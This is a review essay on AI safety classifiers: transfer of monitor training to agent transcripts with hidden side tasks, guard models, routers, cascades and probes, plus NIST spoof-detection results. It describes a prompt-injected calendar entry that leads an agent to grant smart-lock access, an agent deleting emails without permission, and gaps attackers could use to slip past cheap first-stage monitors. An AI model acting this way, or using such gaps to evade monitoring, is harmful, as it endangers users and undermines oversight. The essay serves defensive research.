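For example, if training on agent records had raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyber harm would have raised it to 0.89. That share of the gain is surprisingly large because in the cyber conversations a person asks for something harmful, whereas in the agent records the AI misbehaves and the person has done nothing wrong.

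However, some of the gain may have little to do with recognising harm. Training on film reviews improved performance on Covert Reasoning, even though film reviews don't teach a model about hidden maths. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poorly calibrated scores on that dataset. Its scores on the agent records weren't well calibrated either, so part of the 75% could come from learning how to answer this type of question. That would still be useful to a developer, but the gains would stop once the model had learned the format.

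Adding data from a related harm also helped when the developer already had some data on the target harm. The researchers mixed cyber examples into the agent training set, changing the prompt to match each example. Performance on agent records was still improving even when cyber examples outnumbered agent examples 14 to 1.

After one-token training on cyber harm alone, the 8-billion-parameter model also did better when it reasoned in writing before giving a score, with its AUROC rising from 0.84 to 0.94. Classification training made the model mention agents' side tasks more consistently in its reasoning and give higher scores when it mentioned them. In a preliminary trial on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the gains with written reasoning were small and inconsistent, so the benefit may depend on the model.

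Martin and Roger also tried training a model without labels. The model reasons through unlabelled transcripts, trains on its own one-token verdicts and repeats the process. After five rounds it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This could be the paper's most useful result for new threats, where an operator may have plenty of traffic but nobody to label it.

### Overflowing and sticking

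The same experiments produced two failures. In both, the model learned a rule from its training examples and then gave too little weight to the rule in the prompt.

The cyber-trained model also flagged chemical harms and misinformation. This overflowing probably happened because the rule "flag anything harmful" fit its training examples as well as "flag cyberattacks" did. The harmful examples all concerned cyber harm, and the others were harmless by any standard. Developers can prevent overflowing by adding examples on which the two rules give different answers. Inan and colleagues did this in 2023 by sometimes deleting the category that a conversation violated from Llama Guard's prompt and changing the correct answer to "safe". The instruction in the chemical-weapons constitution to pass questions about bombs serves the same purpose.

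An operator who wants broad coverage may not mind if a specialist classifier flags content outside its domain. This becomes a problem when some users are supposed to be exempt. A biomedical researcher with permission to ask about toxins gains very little from it if the cybersecurity classifier is still on and also flags questions about toxins.

A worse problem for the general approach is that a trained model can keep answering its old question when asked a new one. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect cyber harm, then showed it similar conversations with an unrelated question, "Is the user French?" The model kept answering yes to the cyberattacks, although it had answered the question correctly before training. The earlier tests hadn't revealed this because the model sticks to its old task when the new data resembles the old data, and agent records look quite different from cyber conversations.

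Unfortunately, those are the conditions in which an operator would most want to change what a detector flags. When a company rewrites its biology policy, its traffic stays the same. A classifier fine-tuned under the old policy could still apply it when given the new one, and the operator might not notice, since most of the verdicts would be correct under both.

Li and colleagues found something similar in DynaGuard-8B, a guard fine-tuned to judge conversations against user-written rules. They took conversations that violated a policy, deleted only the violated rules, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should have. DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, compared with 64% for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, or 82% when the Qwen3 model reasoned in writing. Shuffling the order of the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues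 conclude that the fine-tuning eroded the model's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model DynaGuard was fine-tuned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

To correct both failures, Martin and Roger follow classification training with general training on all kinds of instructions. In their tests, this largely worked and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. It probably works because the instructions vary, so a model that ignores the prompt does badly.

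The researchers did all the classification training before the instruction training. They had 3,000 classification examples with one token each, and 200,000 instruction examples averaging 4,000 tokens each. If they had shuffled the two together, classification would have made up about one token in 270,000, and the model would barely have learned it. In all three sizes of model, the benefit of training on classification first survived the 800 million tokens of instruction training that followed.

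Another remedy is to do the classification training on examples whose correct label depends on the prompt. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on pairs in which the agent's record stays the same and the policy changes, or the reverse, so the model can't succeed by memorising what a violation looks like. Their policies ranged from 1 to 100 rules. On test examples made the same way, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best rival they could run on their own machines. On DynaBench, a test of custom policies from DynaGuard's developers, AdaGuard scored 76.8% and DynaGuard-8B 80.1%. Each guard did better on its own developers' test, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how well a model follows "any policy".

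### One small guard for several formats

Harm also appears in different formats. Private data could leak in a user's question, a chatbot's answer or one step in an agent's long record. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.86 on ordinary prompts and responses but only 0.10 on a benchmark of agent records.

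The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, records of a single agent and records of several agents working together. This gave them about 8,500 examples. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the model's internal representations of two versions of the same case, when both have the same label. Without the second term, average F1 on the new formats fell by about 0.2.

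The third term concerns confidence. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and $r$ the average probability that it gives to the correct label on the other versions. The penalty is

$$0.2\max(0,\,c-r-0.05)^2 + 0.1\max(0,\,r-c-0.05)^2$$

The penalty for overconfidence is therefore twice the penalty for underconfidence of the same size. Pham and colleagues chose this weighting because an operator can send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but a confident mistake goes through without review.

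They compared the result, UniGuard, with a detector built for each kind of task. The scores are F1:

| Guard | Built for | Agent records (ATBench) | Agent records under a policy (PolicyGuardBench) | Custom policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard-0.6B | All of these | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
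| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DynaGuard-4B | Custom policies | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

UniGuard has the best average of the small guards, and it kept almost all of its starting model's accuracy on prompts and responses. But each specialist does best on its own task. If an operator could always send an item to the right specialist, the three would average 0.78, compared with 0.69 for UniGuard. Most of that difference comes from PolicyGuardBench, where PolicyGuard may have an advantage because the same researchers made both. When Pham and colleagues added examples with policies from that benchmark's training set, UniGuard's score there rose to 0.70.

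F1 also makes some of these guards look better than they are. Feng and colleagues count 267 violations among DynaBench's 543 test items, so a guard that flagged every item would score 0.66. AgentDoG also scored 0.66, and UniGuard's 0.75 is only 0.09 higher.

The confidence training is arguably more useful in practice than the F1 scores. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold above which the guard decides alone, chosen so that it would handle at least 80% of cases in development. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard handled 73% to 78% of cases, whereas a version without the confidence term handled only 34% to 42% and would have sent the rest to reviewers. However, UniGuard was less accurate on the cases it decided. On agent records, for example, its F1 on those cases was 0.75, compared with 0.88 for the version without the confidence term.

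### Does breadth cost accuracy where it matters most?

Critics of general detectors can accept all of this and still say that a developer should not give up any accuracy in detecting weapons content in order to detect insults as well. OpenAI partly agrees. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks.

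But a trained classifier can outperform a general model without being narrow. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested guards that check an agent's proposed actions against a written policy. General models with the policy in their prompt missed between 10% and 17% of violations, while a guard trained on policy data missed about 8%. The trained guard's miss rate was about the same in domains outside its training data (7.9%) as in domains it was trained on (8.2%), so it seems to have learned to apply policies in general, not just a particular set.

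Broad training can help a specialist. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled under a different rule. With a fifth of the training data, it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model did with all of it. Martin and Roger's 14-to-1 mixture also supports broad training. If task interference were a serious problem, that much cyber data should have made the model worse at judging agents, but it didn't. However, their tasks didn't conflict much, since an action that is harmful in one is rarely acceptable in another. Interference would be more likely between a policy for security professionals and a policy for teenagers, for example.

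A developer could therefore train a model broadly and then specialise it for the most serious threats. This is a good argument for general training, but a weaker one for running a single general detector on everything.

None of these studies makes the comparison critics care about, between a general detector and an equally well-trained specialist on biological or chemical weapons. Martin and Roger's main tests of transfer used agent records and hidden reasoning, and they told the model that wrote their synthetic conversations to avoid grey areas, where a specialist should help most. Pham and colleagues tested new formats and policies but make no claim about new kinds of harm, and they don't report how many attacks UniGuard would miss at the very low false-alarm rates a large chatbot needs. Transfer has also worked poorly in some other areas, including detecting lies and malicious prompts,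 so a developer can't assume that the 75% figure for transfer from cyber harm to agent monitoring would hold for the next threat.

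## The case for combining them

A developer can combine several specialists instead of choosing between one broad detector and a few narrow ones. The three common ways to do this are to run every specialist on every message, to use a router to pick which specialists examine each message, and to build a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks every message and passes only suspicious ones to a detector that uses more.

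Companies also mix these designs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists classifiers that read the model's activations in sensitive domains and can stop an answer partway, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

### Running every specialist on everything

Claude Opus 5.5 uses the simplest arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the model has separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, and automated checks run on every request. A cybersecurity flag sends the request to Opus 4.8, a flag for biology or model development sends it to Opus 5, and a distillation flag blocks it.

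Each specialist can be as strict as its subject requires. Anthropic says that blocking almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch allowed it to release the model for other uses. False-alarm rates also differ between specialists, and on Opus 5.5 they affect what customers pay. As of September 2026, the biology, distillation and model development classifiers had the lowest rates, and Anthropic charges for requests they stop before any answer appears, but not for requests the cybersecurity classifier stops at the same point.

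If the operator acts on an alarm from any classifier, adding a specialist cannot cause new misses, but it does add false alarms. A plan to hack a chemical plant could still get through if the cybersecurity and chemistry classifiers both give it middling scores below their thresholds. The operator could instead combine the scores, as NIST did with face spoof detectors, so that two middling scores together trigger an alarm.

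*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) replaces the usual model for each moderation policy with detectors for much narrower things, such as particular kinds of hateful language, and expresses each policy as a decision rule based on their scores. When the policy changes, the operator adjusts the rule and keeps the detectors. This only works if the existing detectors pick up whatever the new policy covers.

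Running specialists in parallel also costs more, though not always in proportion to their number. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) compared one long prompt containing four moderation policies with a separate prompt for each policy. Checking 50,000 comments would cost about $762 with the combined prompt and $1,137 with separate prompts that included worked examples. The combined prompt was between 2% and 14% less accurate, depending on the policy and model. For most operators, the better accuracy of separate prompts would be worth paying about 50% more.

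Shrinking the specialists doesn't make them proportionally faster. *Exstill* (2026), a report by chip designers who want to sell a more specialised processor, measured how fast language models produce text for a single user on an Nvidia B300. A model with half a billion parameters was only about three times as fast as one sixteen times larger, because much of the time spent on each token is overhead that doesn't shrink with the model.

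### Routing each message to the right specialist

A router avoids running irrelevant specialists. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of this for AI safety in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They argue that a single guard suffers from task interference because different threats need different decision rules. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but the text of the exchange may contain nothing hateful, violent or criminal.

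To test this, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, relabelled under 15 categories of harm. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation. The researchers kept the models' label for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. Human annotators chose the final label for the other 12,327, which make up only 38% of a benchmark the researchers call human-annotated.

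About half of the conversations are unsafe, and 35% of those fall into more than one category. In one of these, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

The RouteGuard system has five experts, each a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. One covers agent safety and another covers non-violent misconduct. The cyber expert also covers copyright and sensitive information, the harm expert covers subjects from weapons to self-harm, and the social expert covers hate speech, misinformation, politics and sexual content. In training, each expert learned to list violations in its own domain and to answer "none" to everything else, including violations in another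 expert's domain.

The router is another Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation and writes out the set of experts to call. For the smart-lock case, the right set is agent, cyber and non-violent misconduct. For a harmless conversation the router should write an empty set, which Mo and colleagues call the null route, and then no expert runs. Otherwise the system combines the experts' answers by taking their union:

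$$V(x)=\bigcup_{i\in R(x)}E_i(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the set of experts that the router calls for conversation $x$, $E_i(x)$ is the list of violations that expert $i$ finds, and $V(x)$ is the final list. If $V(x)$ is empty, the system treats the conversation as safe.

Even with the union, RouteGuard raises an alarm only if the router calls an expert and that expert finds something. An expert can correct a false alarm from the router, but it can't catch a harmful message that the router doesn't send it. If a router picked the right domain for 95% of harmful messages, and the right expert recognised 95% of the messages it received, the system would catch only about 90%. The router also has to detect whether a message is harmful at all, so RouteGuard still depends on a general detector for its most basic decision.

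### How much the routing helped

Mo and colleagues held out two of the nine sources, one of real chatbot conversations and one from OpenAI, to test the systems on unfamiliar material. For comparison, they fine-tuned several single guard models on the same training data. The table shows percentage accuracy at telling safe from unsafe content, and F1 out of 100 for naming the categories. Macro F1 gives rare and common categories equal weight, while micro F1 pools all the labels.

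| System | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: macro F1 | Familiar: micro F1 | Held-out: accuracy | Held-out: macro F1 | Held-out: micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.99 | 70.54 | 71.84 | 81.45 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Single Llama Guard 3-8B | 88.20 | 68.80 | 70.35 | 84.77 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21 | 70.24 | 71.88 | 86.76 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19 | 70.99 | 72.21 | 87.09 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

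On familiar sources, RouteGuard's accuracy is only 0.2 points higher than that of the best 8-billion-parameter single model, a difference of about ten conversations in a test set of roughly 5,160. Retraining either system with a different random seed could plausibly reverse that lead.

The gain on held-out sources is more convincing, especially for naming categories. But RouteGuard's higher accuracy there doesn't mean it caught more harm. Its F1 for recognising unsafe conversations was 66.33, practically the same as Llama Guard 3's 66.11. If $e$ is the share of verdicts that are wrong and $F$ is this F1 as a fraction, the share of all conversations that a system correctly flags is

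$$\frac{eF}{2(1-F)}$$

That works out to 12.7% for RouteGuard with the 8B router and 14.9% for Llama Guard 3. On the 6,663 held-out conversations, RouteGuard therefore missed about 140 more harmful ones than Llama Guard 3 and raised about 300 fewer false alarms, as one would expect when the router and an expert both have to agree. That might be the right tradeoff for a busy chatbot, but probably not for a weapons classifier. Llama Guard 3 might have produced similar results with a different threshold.

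Routing itself was hard. When Mo and colleagues connected the same five experts to four older kinds of router, accuracy on familiar sources fell to between 71% and 80%, well below that of any of the fine-tuned single models.

### Interference or just a bigger system?

RouteGuard with the 8B router has 11 billion parameters in total, so its small lead over the single 8B model could come from size alone. RouteGuard with the 4B router is a fairer comparison because it has 7 billion parameters, and it roughly ties with the 8B model on familiar sources.

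Mo and colleagues also tried replacing the specialists with five general experts, each trained on all 15 categories with a different random seed. The general experts did slightly better on macro F1 when a 0.6B router called two per message, but the specialists did better with a 4B router. So specialisation seems to help only when the router is good enough to use it.

The best evidence for interference comes from comparing specialists with single models of the same size, domain by domain. The scores are macro F1.

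| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cyber | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

The specialists are far ahead on agent safety at both sizes, and the smallest specialist beats the largest single model by 11 points. In other domains, the gap is small or shrinks as the models grow, and the large single model does better on social harms. If interference were a general problem, it should appear in more than one domain at 8 billion parameters. Agent records also look quite different from ordinary chats, so the format may explain part of the difficulty.

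These results seem to conflict with those of Martin and Roger, whose monitor for AI agents kept improving as they added cyber examples. The number of harms checked at once may explain the difference. Martin and Roger checked for one kind of harm at a time and changed the prompt to match. The single models in GuardZoo have to check for all 15 categories at once, like the less accurate combined prompt in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. Interference may therefore come less from sharing one model between tasks than from checking for every harm at once.

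Training a model on several tasks together can make it worse at each, but separate experts aren't the only remedy. In *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023) used a shared model to detect sexism, hate speech and toxic language, and gave it information about which task it was doing. This reduced the harm from joint training and beat the usual multi-task approach.

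The five experts have 3 billion parameters in total, fewer than either of the larger routers. An operator could run all five on every message for less compute than the 8B router alone needs, and routing mistakes could no longer keep a message from the right expert. Mo and colleagues don't report how well that would work, though the comparison would have been especially useful. The router would still be worth having to suppress false alarms, or if the experts were much larger.

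### Adding a new threat

A modular system should also be easier to extend. Mo and colleagues tested this by adding their five domains one at a time. For each, they trained a new expert, left the existing experts unchanged, and updated the router with 20% of the data from all the domains available. They also fine-tuned single models on each new domain in turn. The single models got worse at naming categories they had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, while RouteGuard kept most of its performance.

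This is an advantage for an operator who can't retrain and retest everything. But the router's update included old examples, while the single models' sequential fine-tuning did not. Mixing the same 20% into their training might have prevented much of the forgetting. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this older data. It also needs labelled examples of the new threat, so someone must already have noticed the threat.

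### Cascades

A cascade divides the work by difficulty instead of subject. Its average cost per message is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $C_2$ is the cost of the second, and $f$ is the fraction of harmless messages that the first stage passes on. Harmful messages are so rare that they barely affect the total. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the second and passes on 5% of traffic, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the second stage on everything.

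In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a good first stage for detecting requests about biological weapons. Their detectors read only the prompt. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them on disguised questions and on attacks that people had written against other classifiers.

The two best candidates reused the main model's computations. One was a probe that scored each token, kept a running average that favoured recent tokens, and took the highest value. It did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous sentences have little effect on the average of a long text. The other was a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained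 as a classifier. It did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

Putting either of these in front of a full-size classifier cut computation by more than 90% with no significant loss of performance. Sometimes the cascade even did better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two models make different mistakes. The weaker model runs first and, if it is lenient, screens out many harmless prompts that the stronger one would have wrongly flagged, but very few harmful prompts that the stronger one would have caught.

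### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic then built cascades for live use. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described an exchange classifier that was harder to fool than the older pair of input and output classifiers but needed 50% more compute, so they put a model about a third of the classifier's size in front of it. Both models read the prompt and the answer so far, and the smaller one passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

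This cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but only part of the reduction came from the cascade, since a newer second-stage classifier cut compute threefold on its own. The small first-stage model had also come to use about 77% of the remaining compute. It needed a third as much compute per input as the larger model, but it processed every input, while the larger model processed a tenth of them.

A probe solved that problem. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. For those, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also gives a score, and the system combines the two:

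$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The $z$ values are raw scores, before conversion to the range from 0 to 1. Averaging helps because the errors of the probe and the classifier are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
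| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, and emphasises that the refusal rate fell by 87% from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. These rates come from different periods and models, so small differences may not mean much. The cascade clearly saved a lot of compute, but there's little sign it reduced refusals.

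All the stages in this system enforce the same rule about weapons, so the cascade reduces the compute a specialist needs without broadening what it detects. Cunningham and colleagues trained their first stage to detect jailbreak attempts as well as subject matter, whereas OpenAI's biology cascade starts with a topic filter. The difference could matter when a user disguises the subject, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", because a topic filter might classify the request as a question about cooking.

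### What the first stage lets through

In a cascade, the strong model doesn't check prompts that the weak first model classifies as safe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by writing a harmful prompt that the weak model misclassifies. They tested only attacks written by people who knew nothing about these detectors, so their results don't show how easy that would be.

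Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattack requests uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags prompts with high scores, and sends those in between to Gemini with a written instruction to judge them. This combines a specialist with a general detector, and each partly makes up for the other's errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% on its own and the chosen probe had 2.64%. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more than the optimal share to Flash made the results worse, although the error bars are too wide to be sure of the exact ranking.

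Escalating uncertain cases relies on the small model being uncertain when it's wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a 4-billion-parameter guard reviews the cases that a 0.8-billion-parameter guard is uncertain about. But *SafeRoute* (2025) found that a small guard's uncertainty was a poor guide to which examples needed a larger model. A router trained to recognise hard examples chose better on all but one dataset.

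Benchmarks may not reveal whether a cheap first stage discards the difficult cases that the second stage is meant to judge. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) introduced a 395-million-parameter classifier that matched much larger guards that write out their reasoning, at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper suggests that either this work doesn't require reasoning or current benchmarks are too easy to reward it. If the benchmarks are too easy, a first stage could do well on them and still discard the difficult cases.

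A combined system could fail badly on long prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers hid cyberattack requests in whole code repositories. Used alone at its normal threshold, a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 99% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. With that probe as the first stage, Flash would have received hardly any of these attacks unless the operator set a much lower threshold and paid to run Flash on far more traffic. A probe that averaged over short stretches and kept the highest result missed only 3%, but the researchers had to test long prompts separately to discover the problem.

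## What biometric spoof tests show about uneven coverage

In 2023, NIST tested 82 face spoof detection algorithms on nine types of attack and published a separate error rate for each type. Algorithms that caught every attack of one type often missed a large share of attacks of another.

### How NIST ran the test

The trial was free and open to developers worldwide, and 45 entered, with up to two algorithms each. They sent compiled software to NIST, which ran it on its own computers using images it kept private. Mei Ngan, who led the work, said the programme checks whether software can detect what its developers claim it can, according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*.

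Each algorithm scored images from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). It had no extra sensors and could not prompt the person to blink or turn their head. The test used about 21,000 genuine photos and 20,000 attack photos, plus a much smaller set of videos.

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, where someone tries to pass as another person, and 27 of them also on detecting evasion, where someone tries not to be recognised. They used the impersonation attacks in both tasks, because anyone who passes as someone else also hides their own identity. The evasion task added attacks that only conceal identity, such as protective face masks.

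NIST didn't tell developers which attacks it would use, although public sources describe all of them. It wanted to encourage broad detection and discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. Afterwards, it named only the types that several developers could detect well: photos (printed or replayed on a tablet), flexible silicone masks and protective masks. The other six types are still identified only by number, so readers can't tell why Type 4, for example, was so difficult to detect.

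For its main results, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to flag 1% of the genuine photos, then measured its miss rate on each type of attack. Within a task, NIST used the same genuine photos for every attack type, so each algorithm's threshold stayed the same. Any differences in an algorithm's miss rate between types were therefore due to the attacks.

### Good on one attack, poor on another

The table shows miss rates on the impersonation task for five of the strongest algorithms. NIST labels each algorithm with a short form of its developer's name and a number, so idrnd-001 comes from the company ID R&D.

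| Algorithm | Type 1 | Silicone mask (Type 3) | Type 4 | Type 7 | Photo (Type 8) | Photo, zoomed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idrnd-001 | 10% | 2% | 42% | 42% | 0% | 0.5% |
| cyberlink-002 | 18% | 1% | 13% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 60% |
| kakao-001 | 7% | 49% | 66% | 6% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| stcon-001 | 13% | 0% | 19% | 72% | 1.5% | 6% |
| alice-001 | 52% | 1% | 56% | 11% | 0% | 22% |

Idrnd-001 missed none of the 1,417 photos, so it would have looked perfect to a buyer who tested it only on photos. At the same threshold, it missed 42% of Type 4 and Type 7 attacks. Stcon-001 missed no silicone masks but missed 72% of Type 7 attacks, while cyberlink-002 missed almost none of that type.

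ISO/IEC's measure is the miss rate on the most successful type of attack. By that measure, idrnd-001 was the best of all 82 algorithms on this task, because every other algorithm missed more than 42% of at least one type. Its average miss rate across the six columns is only about 16%.

Ability carried over to some extent between the six sets of images. Idrnd-001 ranked in the top ten on all six, and many other entrants did badly on every set. The median algorithm missed about 40% of ordinary photos and nearly 90% of Type 7. But a high rank is of little use to an operator if the detector still misses two attacks in five. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that ten developers each came first in at least one category, which doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

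The choice depends on which attacks the buyer expects. If $w_k$ is the share of attacks that belong to type $k$, and $m_k$ is the detector's miss rate on that type, its overall miss rate is

$$M=\sum_k w_k m_k$$

The better detector depends on how often attackers use each method. If 90% of attackers held a photo close to the camera and 10% used Type 7, idrnd-001 would miss about 5% of attacks and cyberlink-002 about 54%. If the proportions were reversed, idrnd-001 would miss 38% and cyberlink-002 7%.

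The winner of LivDet-Iris 2023, an iris-spoofing competition, depended on how the organisers weighted the types of attack. An algorithm from the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD did best under their weighted score, with an average error of 37.31%. When they gave every type of attack equal weight, an algorithm from the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture won with 22.15%. The organisers' summary appears on the US National Science Foundation's repository page for *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*.

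A small test can also overstate a detector's accuracy. When NIST compared stills with videos on a subset of 79 impersonation attacks, cyberlink-002 missed none of the stills. But 54 of the 79 attacks were photos or replays with the frame in view, which it rarely missed anyway, and only 15 were Type 1, a type it missed 18% of the time in the main test.

Fingerprint detectors have similar gaps. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on fakes made from several materials, including some cast from moulds that the researchers reconstructed from fingerprints left on a smartphone screen. For two of the materials used in these moulds, the detectors often missed more than half of the fakes. A separate detector, which worked from phone photos of fingers, was at least 95% accurate on iPhone and Samsung images but only 56% accurate on images from a Huawei phone. Its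 training data included images from the iPhone and Samsung phones but not the Huawei. Studies that test detectors on unfamiliar datasets often find similar drops.

One detector can still lead across a whole set of tests. The German company Dermalog had the highest accuracy in all four evaluations of the 2025 iris competition, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025). But in the fingerprint competition the same year, its detector for contact scanners accepted 96.2% of the fakes as genuine at the organisers' fixed threshold.

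### When the edge of the photo is out of view

NIST's photo attacks came in two versions. In the ordinary version, the frame of the printed photo or tablet and the hands holding it are usually visible. In the zoomed version, they are out of view, but the face is still fake. Both sets contain 1,417 images, so the second is probably a cropped version of the first.

| Algorithm | Missed with frame and hands in view | Missed when zoomed in |
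|---|---|---|
| idrnd-001 | 0% | 0.5% |
| alice-001 | 0% | 22% |
| hyperverge-002 | 0.1% | 15% |
| cyberlink-002 | 1.6% | 60% |
| pxl-001 | 37% | 19% |
| yoonik-002 | 60% | 37% |

The most likely explanation for cyberlink-002's collapse is that it had learned to detect a rectangular border or a pair of hands. These are incidental cues, which often accompany an attack but aren't what makes it one. An algorithm that relies on them can score very well when they are visible, but miss the attack when someone holds the photo so close to the camera that the border and hands are out of frame.

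Ngan and colleagues write that zooming in increased error rates for all algorithms, but their full results show that several weaker algorithms improved, including the last two in the table. Those algorithms may rely on the texture of paper or a screen, which is easier to see close up. They may also have reacted to the zooming itself, which can't be ruled out because NIST doesn't list a zoomed set of genuine photos for comparison. Zooming may have affected cyberlink-002 in other ways too, such as by changing the size of the face in the image. So the experiment strongly suggests that cyberlink-002 relied on the frame and hands, but doesn't prove it.

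One remedy is to make the detector ignore everything except the face. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) describes a language model that examines face images using software tools. The model is instructed to ignore black borders and anything else outside the face, and to look for physical signs such as unnatural flatness, screen glare or moiré (the ripple pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen).

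A visible tablet frame is an excellent reason to suspect an attack, and a careless attacker may leave it in view, so ignoring it would discard real evidence. But treating its absence as a sign of innocence is dangerous. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) notes that people have got around particular contextual cues once they knew how the detector worked. An operator would do better to use the frame as one clue among several and measure how well the detector works without it.

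Video adds evidence that's harder to fake with a still photo, such as a live person's blink every two to four seconds. But not every algorithm in NIST's trial made good use of it. With thresholds set to miss 1% of impersonation attacks, kasikornlabs-000 flagged 19% of genuine people from a still and only 2% from a video of the same session. On the evasion task, at a 1% false-alarm rate, aware-002's miss rate rose from 68% with stills to 81% with video. These comparisons rest on 79 and 209 attack videos, so small differences mean little.

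### The same images, a different question

Some algorithms gave very different results on the same images depending on whether NIST ran their impersonation or evasion detection function. On the 619 images of Type 4 attacks, cyberlink-002 missed 13% with the impersonation function and 63% with the evasion function. Ngan and colleagues found that algorithms generally did better on the same attacks with the impersonation function. They take the differences as evidence that the two functions may target particular types of attack.

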